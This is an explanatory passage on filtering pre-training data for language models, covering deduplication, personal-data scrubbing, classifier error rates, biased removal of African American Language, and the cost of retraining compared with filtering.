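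*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer removed duplicates and near-duplicates to reduce memorisation and scrubbed sensitive personal information from all its pre-training data. Finding every copy is difficult. A filter that removes nine out of ten copies of a CV leaves one for the model to memorise, and only differentially private training limits the effect of a record that the filter missed. Deleting the name and number also leaves the rest of the CV in the corpus, where it could still support membership inference.

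### Classifier errors and the cost of retraining

A filter that misses less unwanted material tends to remove more useful material. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. When they used a classifier to check the flagged documents and removed only those it rated more likely than not to be relevant, the share fell to 0.94%. By that standard, nearly nine-tenths of what the blocklist removed was probably unnecessary. Filtering can also affect some groups' text more than others'. Deas and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed a disproportionate share of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language. If Li and colleagues are right about rare features, removing such text could also leave the direction that represents a minority group more entangled with other directions, and so harder to correct later.

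Rathi and Radford's token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. When they deliberately added a few more errors, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively. In their experiments, this removed more medical ability but also made the models worse at everything else, though this side effect was smaller in larger models.

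Methods for filtering dangerous knowledge out of a corpus can also remove inconvenient information. *Position* (2026) warns of this targeted suppression and adds that someone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

Filtering adds little computation if the developer does it before training. Building and running the most computationally intensive filter in *Deep Ignorance* took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. If the developer discovers the problem after training, removing the material from the corpus means training the model again, which takes about 120 times as much computation as the filtering. Few developers would retrain a model because one applicant asked them to delete her CV, so she would probably have to wait for the next model.
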